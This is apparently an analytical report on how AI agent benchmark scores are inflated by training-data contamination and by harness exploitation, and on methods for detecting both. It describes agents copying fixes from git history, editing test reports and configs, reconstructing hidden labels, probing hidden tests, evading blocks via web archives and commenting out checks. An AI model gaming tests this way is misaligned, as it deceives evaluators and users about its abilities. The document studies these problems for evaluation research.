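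The 500 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified shows that an agent can get a high score without fixing bugs or remembering the fixes. That removes one reason for believing Claude Opus 5's 97.0% on the same benchmark, but it doesn't discredit the result. To interpret the 97.0%, readers also need to know something about how the agent got its passes, which the score alone doesn't show.

How much the auditor's advantage matters probably depends on the exploit. An agent could stumble on τ-bench's weakness by giving up. Many programmers know that pytest loads configuration files automatically, and models trained on their code have probably learned it too. But the FrontierSWE exploit, besides planting a score and replacing Python, creates a hidden marker file that makes several tasks skip their checks for cheating. It's hard to see how an agent would think of creating this file without having read the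 grading scripts.

Two of the May results also don't strictly follow the rule that an exploit may use only what a model could do. Some WebArena tasks use a language model as judge. In the exploit run, the program standing in for the agent's model also answered the calls meant for the judge, and it marked the agent correct. A real model acting as the agent couldn't do that, though it could try prompt injection. The leaked answers are enough to pass the 335 tasks that WebArena grades only by matching text, and some others, but passing all 812 depends partly on how Wang and colleagues set up the test.

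The MLE-bench result of 74 out of 75 is doubtful for a different reason: the exploit seems to break BenchJack's own instruction that the agent must not download files to cheat. MLE-bench takes data from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and divides it into a public part for training and a hidden part for grading. The code makes this random-looking division from a fixed starting number, so anyone who repeats the procedure on the original data gets the same division. The exploit downloads the original data from Kaggle, repeats the division and submits the true labels. This works, and an agent with internet access could do it. Cutting off internet access would block this route.

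These objections make individual figures less certain, but they don't affect the results on SWE-bench Verified or AgentBench's database tasks, where the agent only has to submit a patch or an answer.

An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds an exploit. When Zhu and colleagues assessed SWE-bench Verified in 2025, they found no vulnerabilities and wrote that "the evaluation process is secure". They had checked that the agent couldn't access the host computer's files or the reference solution. The nine-line exploit works without either, because it runs entirely inside the container and changes the test report. Zhu and colleagues gave MLE-bench the same verdict because the agent couldn't access the true labels, but they didn't consider that it might reconstruct them. BenchJack's failures are also limited evidence. Its exploit scored zero on four of AgentBench's five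 task types, which shows only that this exploit didn't work on them. When Wang and colleagues repaired the flaws and ran the tool again, it found new ways to exploit several benchmarks.

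## Cases that test the line between the two

Unlike BenchJack's small stand-in program, the models on a leaderboard could have memorised answers. They also work in a sandbox full of files, often with an internet connection. If a model submits the human-written fix word for word, the fix could have come from its training or from the sandbox.

One way to separate the two threats is by when the agent gets illegitimate help. It is contamination if the help comes through training, before the run, and harness exploitation if it comes through the environment during the run. The harness prepares the sandbox as well as grading the work, so an answer left where the agent can read it is a weakness in the harness even if the grader works perfectly.

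Evaluators can check the verdict by closing the route the agent used and repeating the task. They might delete a file, block a website or move the grader out of the agent's reach. An advantage that came through that route should disappear, while one that came from training should remain.

### The fix in the project's own history

Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, stores a project's saved versions in a hidden folder. When a project is set back to just before the human fix, the visible files change, but the later versions may remain in that folder. In 2025, a bug report on SWE-bench's GitHub page (issue 465) showed that agents could search the full history and find the change that fixed the bug they were given.

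*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes an agent that found the reference solution to a SWE-bench Pro task in the repository's history, using three commands. The task came from Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The agent searched the history for the function name `ensure_type`, picked out a promising change and printed its full text.

Copying a known fix from the sandbox is harness exploitation, although it resembles contamination. A model whose training ended before anyone wrote the fix could have copied it just as easily.

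Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a sealed rerun of SWE-bench Pro at Cursor, which makes coding agents. An AI auditor first read 731 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent had searched the git history for the fix in 9% of all traces and had found it on the public web in 57%. Cursor then removed the history until scoring and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

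The drop shows that some of the advantage came through the environment, but far fewer passes were lost than were copied. Opus 4.8 originally passed about 637 tasks, and by the auditor's count it retrieved the fix in about 400 of them. With the sandbox sealed, it passed only about 100 fewer tasks. In most of the other 300 cases, it presumably either could have repaired the bug without looking up the fix or remembered the fix from training. The rerun doesn't show which, so passing a task in the sealed sandbox doesn't prove skill.

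IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, shows a similar pattern. Its developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the git history. If it could have solved none of those tasks by itself, its true score would be about 61%. Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* page lists 76.2% without explanation. If that figure comes from a corrected run, the model could pass most of the affected tasks without the history.

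The same page describes a training method in which the model learns from "commit transitions", the recorded changes in a project's history. If those changes included some from SWE-bench's projects, the model could have been trained on a fix and then found it again in the sandbox. Removing the history from the sandbox would have prevented only the second exposure.

### Answers on the web

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent must answer by searching the web, so its designers can't disconnect the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects its BrowseComp results. An improved check found 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had answered by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the agents got 8 right again. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions.

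All 11 cases were exploitation by the timing criterion, because the help came from the web during the run. Judging by the rerun, only three of the passes seem to have depended on that help. For a single agent, Anthropic found three such answers and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which also lowered the score by 0.24 points. Marking the team's 11 answers wrong would have lowered its score by 0.87 points. Marking an answer wrong removes credit that the agent got improperly, whereas a rerun estimates what the agent can do without the leak, so evaluators need to say which they did.

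Terminology for these cases is inconsistent. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Anthropic calls answers retrieved from the web "contamination" in one place and "cheating" elsewhere in the same document. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) also uses "contamination" for something that happens during a run, and divides it into three levels. The mildest is a search result that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The next is a page that reveals the context, such as the article on which the question is based. The most serious is a page that contains both the question and its answer.

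The middle level shows a limit of the timing criterion, which identifies when help arrived but not whether it was illegitimate. Finding the original article may be the right thing to do on a benchmark that tests whether an agent can track down an obscure fact, but it is a shortcut on one that tests independent reasoning. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task on which an agent found smallpt, a small published program for rendering images that had inspired the task but wasn't a solution to it. They decline to dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. That seems right, unless the benchmark is presented as a measure of what an agent can do without outside references.

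### An answer file that anyone can download

NetArena's public code repository contains a file of 5,000 questions and their correct answers. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent can pass all of these tasks by opening the file and finding the entry that matches each question.

An agent that opens the file of answers during a test is exploiting the harness. But because the repository is public, a developer collecting code for training could also copy the file, and a model trained on it might later give the answers without opening anything, which would be contamination. The same file can lead to either problem depending on how it is used, so the criterion has to apply to each passing result and not to the benchmark as a whole.

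Wang and colleagues write that "isolation cannot help" with this flaw. The claim is too strong for the exploit they describe, because an agent with no copy of the file and no internet connection can't carry out the first step. But it is true of a model that has already memorised the file. Whether a sealed sandbox solves the problem therefore depends on when the model's training data was collected and whether it included the file.

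### A habit learned in training

Training can also teach a model to look for answers without teaching it the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a model that copies a fix gets the same reward as one that writes its own.

Poolside, the AI company where Adams and colleagues work, found such a habit in its model Laguna M.1. During one training run, the model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump. The agent had been searching the git history. When the team removed the history, the agent looked for the project on GitHub. After the team blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site, though not all of these attempts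 worked.

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed similar behaviour. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that the model learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added a rule-based filter and a judging model to suppress this, but the behaviour persisted in the standard SWE-bench Pro environment.

These scores reflect harness exploitation, although the cause lies in training. All of a model's skills come from training, including the legitimate ones, and a score is contaminated only if training exposed the model to the test's tasks or answers. Laguna M.1 had learned where to look, but it got the fixes themselves from the sandbox or the web. If the agent can't reach an answer, the habit doesn't raise its score.

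The habit does make a sealed rerun harder to carry out. If Poolside had removed only the git history, the agent might still have passed many tasks by finding the same fixes on GitHub. An evaluator who didn't read the traces could have mistaken those passes for skill or memory.

Sometimes harness exploitation and data contamination lead to identical submissions. Jain mentions an agent that obtained a task's hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. A model that remembered the message from training could have submitted the same patch and received the same grade. The trace would show the first agent opening the test files but might show nothing unusual for the second.

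### Answers supplied by the submitter

The people who submit an agent to a leaderboard can also provide the answers. The Terminal-Bench team lists several incidents. OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored in its program file, and OpenBlock later apologised publicly. Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder while setting up, which QuantFlow said was an accident. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team removed OB-1 and Pilot from the leaderboard and changed the affected ForgeCode results to zero.

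ForgeCode is easy to classify because the solutions arrived during the run. OB-1 is harder, since its solutions were ready before the run but hadn't come through training. The criterion should therefore be whether the help was in the model's weights when the run began. OB-1's solutions were in the scaffold, so putting the same model in a different scaffold would remove them, whereas a memorised answer would stay with the model.

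So OB-1's score wasn't contaminated, but saying that the model exploited the harness would be misleading, because it may have only used what its scaffold provided. The Terminal-Bench team reserves "cheating" for submitters who alter the benchmark or give their agent information about particular tasks, and uses "reward hacking" for models that exploit loopholes. This distinction is useful for assigning blame, and it also covers an earlier OB-1 submission in which OpenBlock gained an advantage by changing the time limits, without any leaked answers.

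### Defective tests

An agent can also do the work honestly and get the wrong grade. In OpenAI's February 2026 review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 35.5% had tests that required code details the task didn't specify, like the test requiring `get_annotation`. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for features the description didn't mention. In one such task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change repaired three faults in a function, but the task describes only one. Models often fix that one correctly and still fail because the tests cover all three.

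The 59.4% of the reviewed tasks with serious flaws of any kind amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because o3 hadn't consistently solved the reviewed tasks in 64 attempts, and tests that reject good work are likely to be concentrated among them.

OpenAI mainly found tests that correct solutions could fail, which lowers scores. Wang and colleagues report this finding backwards, writing that over half of OpenAI's sample had flawed tests that incorrect solutions could pass. SWE-bench does have tests that accept wrong patches, but the 59.4% doesn't measure how common they are.

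The February report recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them to be broken, and a separate group of software engineers put the number at 249. Some of the faults, such as overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, tend to make good work fail. Other tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A pass for an incomplete fix is unearned even if the agent believed it had finished.

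Setting aside those lenient tests, roughly a quarter of SWE-bench Pro's tasks still have faults that should make an honest agent fail. A score much above 75% is therefore a little suspicious. The best models had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% before Cursor sealed its sandbox. An agent can sometimes pass a broken task by guessing what the test requires, but an agent that has memorised or retrieved the human fix doesn't need to guess. Defective tests can therefore increase the advantage from both contamination and exploitation. They may also account for part of Opus 4.8's 14-point drop, since some of the fixes it wrote without help could have been correct and still failed.

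Repairing defective tasks should raise the scores of honest agents, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and released a corrected version. Scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while the ranking hardly changed. Defects that lower every agent's score by a similar amount distort comparisons less than memorised answers, which may help one model much more than another.

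### One threat or two?

There is a good case for treating contamination and exploitation as a single threat of leaked answers. Django's username fix is the same text whether an agent recalls it from training or retrieves it from GitHub. The resulting score is equally misleading to a company choosing an agent to repair its private code. Jain therefore calls retrieval during a run "runtime contamination".

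Many exploits don't involve the benchmark's answers. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run. An agent saved the results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, so the test timed the lookup instead of the program. Hamin and Edelman found agents that crashed a server with a flood of requests when the task was to break in through a particular security flaw. Protecting the answers better would not have prevented either exploit.

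Hamin and Edelman divide the cases differently. They use "solution contamination" for finding information that gives away the solution, which includes copying from the git history, and "grader gaming" for exploiting a weakness in the scoring. This distinction helps an evaluator decide whether to hide an answer or repair a grader. But both categories describe what an agent does during a run, so an answer recalled from training does not clearly fit either one.

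Shao and colleagues offer a broader account that unites the two threats. In it, a benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and people then read the score as evidence of an ability that the run didn't require. The shortcut could be a public solution, a hidden file, revealing feedback, a predictable method of generating tasks or a fault in the scoring. The account covers both crashed servers and copied patches. Used as a definition of a misleading score, it could also cover memorised answers.

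Auditing traces works less well for finding memorised answers. Shao and colleagues tested their audit tool against human judgements of 53 traces from a benchmark of research-level science problems. Reviewers judged that the agent had copied from the source paper in 38 traces and worked out the answer in 12. In the other three, the model had given a memorised answer without using any tools, and Shao and colleagues classed these as out of scope. Their tool checks for an exposed resource and evidence that the agent used it, and recall may leave no such evidence.

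Whether to treat harness exploitation and data contamination as one problem depends on the purpose. They are the same kind of problem for someone deciding whether a score supports a claim about ability. An evaluator trying to explain why an agent passed a particular task needs to distinguish the two, because they can find and remove an answer in the sandbox, but changing the sandbox doesn't remove an answer from the model's weights.

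## Detecting contamination and measuring its effect

Evaluators cannot search a model's weights for a leaked answer the way they can search the files in a sandbox. Developers can search their own training data, though reworded copies are easy to miss. Outsiders seldom can, because few companies publish what their models trained on. In the trace of a run, a remembered fix may also look like one the model worked out itself. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs that a model has already seen a benchmark, then try to estimate how much this affected its score.

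### Published order against shuffled order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for contamination with a known rate of false alarms. The test uses the order of a benchmark's questions, which in many benchmarks is arbitrary but fixed in the file that people download. A model that never saw the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on several copies may have learned the order along with the questions.

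The test needs the model's log probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the sum of their logarithms measures how likely the model finds the whole text. The tester computes this sum for the questions in their published order, then for m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles come out as more likely than the published order, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

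The published order and 99 shuffles make 100 orders to rank. If the model never saw the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. If it does come first, k is 0 and p is 1/100, or 0.01, which is good evidence of contamination. If four shuffles rank above it, p is 5/100, or 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. If 49 rank above it, p is 0.5, which is not evidence of contamination.

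With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, however much more probable the published order is under the model than the shuffled ones. Reaching one in a million would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this by splitting the benchmark into about 50 blocks. In each block, they compare the model's score for the published order with its average score for shuffled orders, then test whether the differences are above zero overall. This gives very small p-values with far less computation.

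To check the method, the researchers trained a small model on text that included ten test sets, each repeated a known number of times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it became reliable at about four copies. The researchers then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, but this is only borderline evidence given that they made nearly 40 comparisons.

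The test has two requirements that are often hard to meet. It needs the model's log probabilities, which many companies don't release. It also needs the benchmark's published order to be arbitrary. If a benchmark sorts its bug reports by project and date, a model might assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without ever having seen the file.

The test has a more basic problem for agent benchmarks because it detects only copies of the benchmark file. A model that learned the username fix from Django's own code could get a clean result, because that code doesn't list the tasks in SWE-bench's order. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only word-for-word copies of a test set.

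### What a model can recite

Recall probes are easier to run because they only require sending the model messages. For its February 2026 report on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. A judging model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. Another judge checked whether GPT-5's questions had given away the solution in the strongest cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

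All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so its report shows that the benchmark is contaminated but not how much this raised any model's score. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch.

Gemini 3 Flash recited the username fix when prompted with little more than the task's identifier, which is hard to explain except by memory. The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code that the human fix deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines were in Astropy before the fix, so a model could know them without having seen the fix, and an agent would find them in its sandbox anyway.

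GPT-5.2's example concerns a Django task about logging in. From part of the description, the model recalled the two lines that the fix adds, which stop the login if the username or password is missing. But it put them before the code that looks for the username under another label, such as an email field, so they would reject some valid logins. In the gold patch, they come after that code. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's version the exact gold patch, but an agent that submitted it could well have failed.

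Chen and colleagues had experts reveal SWE-bench Verified's bug reports to models bit by bit. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled actual lines from the patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more informative because the 65% includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which it can sometimes guess from the bug report.

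Guessing is also a problem for Liang and colleagues' file-naming test, which gives a model the bug report but no code. Some bug reports mention the file, so the researchers also calculated accuracy on reports that contain no file paths or import statements. They also collected 217 mostly newer tasks from SWE-bench's own projects. A model that does worse on these than on the original tasks has probably memorised particular tasks. If it does worse only on projects outside SWE-bench, it probably just knows SWE-bench's projects well.

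In another of their tests, Liang and colleagues deleted every function that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's code also appeared in the repaired original (a token is a word or part of a word). The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench and at most 18% on other benchmarks. This shows that models remember SWE-bench's code unusually well, but it's weaker evidence that they remember the fixes. A fix often changes only a line or two of a function, so most of the matching text could come from the old version.

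The other benchmarks also gave the models less information in some cases. The instructions in RefactorBench, one of the comparison sets, average about 15 tokens, compared with 451 for SWE-bench Verified, so a lower score on RefactorBench is weak evidence that a model memorized SWE-bench Verified.

### Solving the same task five times

A model that can recite a fix when asked may still work the problem out when given the bug as a task. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to distinguish recall from reasoning by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve each of nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions. The model should write the same patch every time if it is remembering the fix, but different patches if it is reasoning. Some variation remains even at the setting that minimises randomness, because of small differences in how the computers process each request.

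On the username task, Opus 4.6 wrote the same patch five times, taking 5.5 seconds on average and giving no analysis first. It did the same on the Django login task. On the Astropy task from OpenAI's report, it wrote five different patches, took about 17 seconds for each and analysed the problem first. Song concludes that earlier evidence of recall had wrongly marked this task as contaminated for Opus 4.6. OpenAI had tested Opus 4.5, which may have memorised something that Opus 4.6 had not, but the finding is also consistent with the original example being weak evidence of contamination.

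The method may misclassify an obvious fix as a remembered one. The username repair replaces only two short patterns, so five attempts could easily produce the same patch without any memory of the fix. Song's better evidence is that the patches for both Django tasks fitted the code even though the model hadn't been shown the repository, which suggests that it remembered the surrounding code. But its Astropy patches also fitted every time, and Song counts those as reasoning, so a fitting patch may reflect familiarity with the project rather than memory of the fix.

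Song reports that the method separated contaminated from genuine tasks perfectly, with a p-value of about 0.012. This result is close to circular, because the tasks were grouped partly by how alike their patches were, which the score also partly measures. The suspected Astropy task was moved to the genuine group because its patches varied, and a task Song had originally chosen for its faulty tests was moved to the contaminated group because its patches were nearly identical. The idea is promising, but nine tasks and one model are too few to show how often the method goes wrong.

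### Comparing passing patches with the human fix

Evaluators can routinely check for copying by measuring how similar an agent's patches are to the gold patches, because they already have both and don't need to run the agent again. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect tasks from its main scores.

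Raghavendra and colleagues screened their own benchmark for contamination. The benchmark asks agents to refactor code, write tests and answer questions about software. They compared the lines added by each passing patch with those added by the gold patch, dividing the number of lines found in both by the number of distinct lines across the two. An exact copy scores 1. On the refactoring tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it was about 0.1.

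They take these figures as evidence against word-for-word copying, but accept that they don't rule out contamination. The figures are less reassuring than they look, partly because the overlap is larger than described. They say the agents share a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch, but two patches of equal length that score 0.51 share about two-thirds of their lines. An average can also hide copying, since a mixture of exact copies and unrelated patches could average 0.5. Some overlap is still natural, because most of the reorganising tasks specify the interface the finished code must have.

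*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in software that runs across several computers, used a more detailed screen for memorisation. Of 204 passing patches, 44 had no line in common with the human fix. Another 53 were logically equivalent to the fix, contained it or formed part of it, so the researchers read the traces for all of them. They also checked whether agents did better on older bugs or in more popular projects, as would be expected if they had memorised fixes. They found no strong evidence of memorisation but wrote that overlap between patches "cannot rule it out entirely".

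Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that similarity between a model's patch and the human fix can mislead in both directions. A model can arrive at the human fix from the bug report alone. Of 61 tasks that leading agents solved although their models had probably not seen the fix, 21 had bug reports that suggested the solution. A model can also remember how a repair works and write it differently. In an example from *PatchBench* (2026), an agent's patch for a security flaw has the same check in the same place as the developer's patch, with the same return value. The agent changed the error messages, added a comment and altered a loop, which would lower a simple text-similarity score without making the patch more original.

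### Disguising the project

Researchers can also change what a model might remember and see whether its score falls. Chen and colleagues did this by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for the three models that attempted all 500 tasks. The largest drop was 14.4 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but they ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall.

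They also applied each part of the disguise to those three models separately. Renaming files, classes and functions lowered pass rates the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rearranging the code within files lowered them by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting the code near the bug by 1.2 to 2.8. Rewording the bug report didn't change the pass rates of two models and lowered the third's by 2.0 points. The models evidently relied much more on the projects' familiar names than on the benchmark's exact wording.

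Some of the new names are misleading as well as unfamiliar. `QuerySet` hints at database queries, but its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting. Chen and colleagues checked that the rearranged and rewritten code still had the bug and passed the regression tests, and reviewers compared 100 examples of each kind of change with the originals. These checks show that the agent had the same bug to fix, but not that the bug was equally easy to find.

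The control uses tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model can't have trained on their fixes, and any drop in its pass rate there should come mainly from the disguise itself. With the disguise, its pass rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified but didn't change on the newer tasks, so the whole 11.2-point drop is an estimate of how much familiarity had raised the score.

This estimate is uncertain because GPT-5.4-mini passed so few of the newer tasks. In those few, the bug report may also have led straight to the right code, so that changing the names hardly mattered. Chen and colleagues ran the control on only one of their four models. Repeating it on several models, with newer tasks as easy as the old ones, would give much more convincing evidence.

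### Setting aside tasks the model probably saw

Evaluators can also leave the tasks unchanged and recalculate the score without the suspect ones. BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues' tool, treats a task as contaminated if the model's training data included the task's project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. The tool needs only the model's text output, its training cutoff date and the project's public history.

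To test whether a project was in the training data, BenchChecker shows the model the beginning of a piece of code that recurs in the project and checks whether the model can supply a particular word that follows. It favours words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context. If a model gets 10% of such words right for projects it has never seen, it should average five correct answers in 50 trials on another unseen project, with about a 0.3% chance of getting 12 or more. A model that gets 12 right has therefore probably trained on the project. This example counts every word equally, but BenchChecker gives more weight to words that are rarer or harder to guess.

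BenchChecker then compares the human fix with the project's code at the cutoff date. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the code from the cutoff date into the buggy version and runs the task's tests. Wu and colleagues checked the whole procedure on three open models whose training data is public. For one model, StarCoder2, BenchChecker flagged about 98% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and 9% of the clean ones.

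Wu and colleagues then applied the tool to leaderboard results from before October 2025. They report each drop as a percentage of the original score, which makes it look larger than the same drop in percentage points. For example, the best result with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed was 394 of 500 tasks, or 78.8%. After they removed suspect tasks, it was 130 of 174, or 74.7%. They report this 4.1-point drop as 5.2%, because 4.1 is 5.2% of 78.8.

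| Model and release date | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Relative drop | Drop in points | Drop in points, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
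| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

The last column adjusts for difficulty because the remaining tasks are harder on average than the full benchmark. Tasks rated as taking an engineer more than an hour make up 9% of the full benchmark but 15% of the 174 that remained for Doubao-Seed. The adjustment applies each model's pass rate on the remaining tasks at each level of difficulty to the full benchmark's mix. For Doubao-Seed, this removes more than two-thirds of the drop. The 1.2 points left are well within what chance could produce with 174 tasks.

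Wu and colleagues emphasise that contamination matters more on harder bugs. On tasks rated at one to four hours, the pass rates of all ten top submissions fell by at least 20% in relative terms. But there are very few such tasks. Doubao-Seed passed 19 of 42 in the full benchmark and 9 of the 25 that remained. At the same pass rate, it would have passed about 11 of the 25, so the reported drop of 20.4% is a difference of about two tasks.

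They also argue that newer models depend less on contamination, since the relative drop fell from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because the same loss in points is a smaller fraction of a higher score. GPT-4 lost 9.5 points and GPT-5 lost 7.4, yet GPT-5's relative drop was a quarter as large. The adjusted figures fall between 2024 and 2025, so there may be a real improvement, but it is much smaller than the relative figures suggest.

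BenchChecker identifies tasks that a model could have memorised. It doesn't show that the model did memorise them, or that remembering the fix was enough to solve the task. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that the top ten submissions consistently failed even though the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them, the agent failed mainly because it looked for the bug in the wrong place.

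The remaining tasks may not be clean either. Every closed model appeared to have trained on all of the benchmark's projects, so whether a task counted as clean depended entirely on whether its fix was still in the code at the cutoff date. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all the models trained on data from 2024 or later. The tasks that count as clean are therefore mostly old ones whose fixes the maintainers later removed or rewrote. A model could have seen those fixes in an older copy of the code or in the project's history. It could also have read about them in discussions or release notes, which BenchChecker doesn't search. GPT-5.2, for example, seems to have learned of `edit_only` from Django's release notes. A small drop may therefore mean that a model relied little on memory or that it also remembered the supposedly clean tasks.

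## Detecting exploitation and measuring how often it happens

Harness exploitation is easier to observe than contamination, which may leave no sign in the run's trace. An agent has to act during the run to exploit a harness, and the trace usually records its commands and their output. Evaluators can read this record afterwards. They can also plant a shortcut in the sandbox and see whether an agent takes it.

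The trace shows what an agent did, but often not whether this affected the score. An agent can read the hidden tests and then write a fix that it would have written anyway, or edit a test file that the harness restores before grading. *BenchShield* (2026) covers 456 traces containing 419 episodes of reward hacking. For almost all of these episodes, the ordinary logs were not enough to establish that the attempt had affected the score. To find out, evaluators need to record additional data inside the harness while the agent runs.

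### Auditing the harness beforehand

An evaluator can audit the harness for flaws before any agent runs, as Wang and colleagues did with BenchJack, and may find some that no model has used yet. Wang and colleagues favour this approach partly because earlier studies had found AI detectors of reward hacking unreliable and easy to fool. But an audit can't show how often agents use the flaws in real runs.

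*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without the source code access that BenchJack had. It found that 16% could be exploited using the task description alone, according to Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. That is far below BenchJack's near-perfect results, and it is still a figure for agents that are trying to cheat.

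### Reading traces afterwards

Early searches for cheating in real runs found very different rates. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and found it in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks. Luo and colleagues, who cite these figures, suggest that the difference may partly reflect how much of the scoring function the agent could see.

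The search methods also differed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that staff first looked for hacking on RE-Bench by reading runs with suspiciously high scores. They found it in three families of tasks, then read every o3 run on those tasks and found far more, because many attempts had failed to produce a high score. Staff couldn't search for unusually high scores on HCAST, where scores stop at 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another model read o3's output and report suspicious runs. The difference between people reading every run and a model choosing which to report could explain some of the gap between 30.4% on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST.

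CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs with a panel of AI reviewers. NIST explains that each reviewer saw the trace, the original score and information about the intended solution, and rated its confidence in any finding from 1 to 10. CAISI counted findings with an average confidence of at least 5, and its staff checked every successful case. Hamin and Edelman give the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution:

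| Benchmark | How the agent cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on known software flaws | Crashing the server instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds based on very few cases. For both SWE-bench figures, each model attempted 498 tasks once. o3 copied from newer code twice, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that worked only for the tests. In one of the five, the bug made an internal check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check by commenting it out.

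Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. Several models edited SWE-bench's test files, but the edits had no effect. These attempts don't raise a model's score, but an evaluator interested in the model's conduct should count them.

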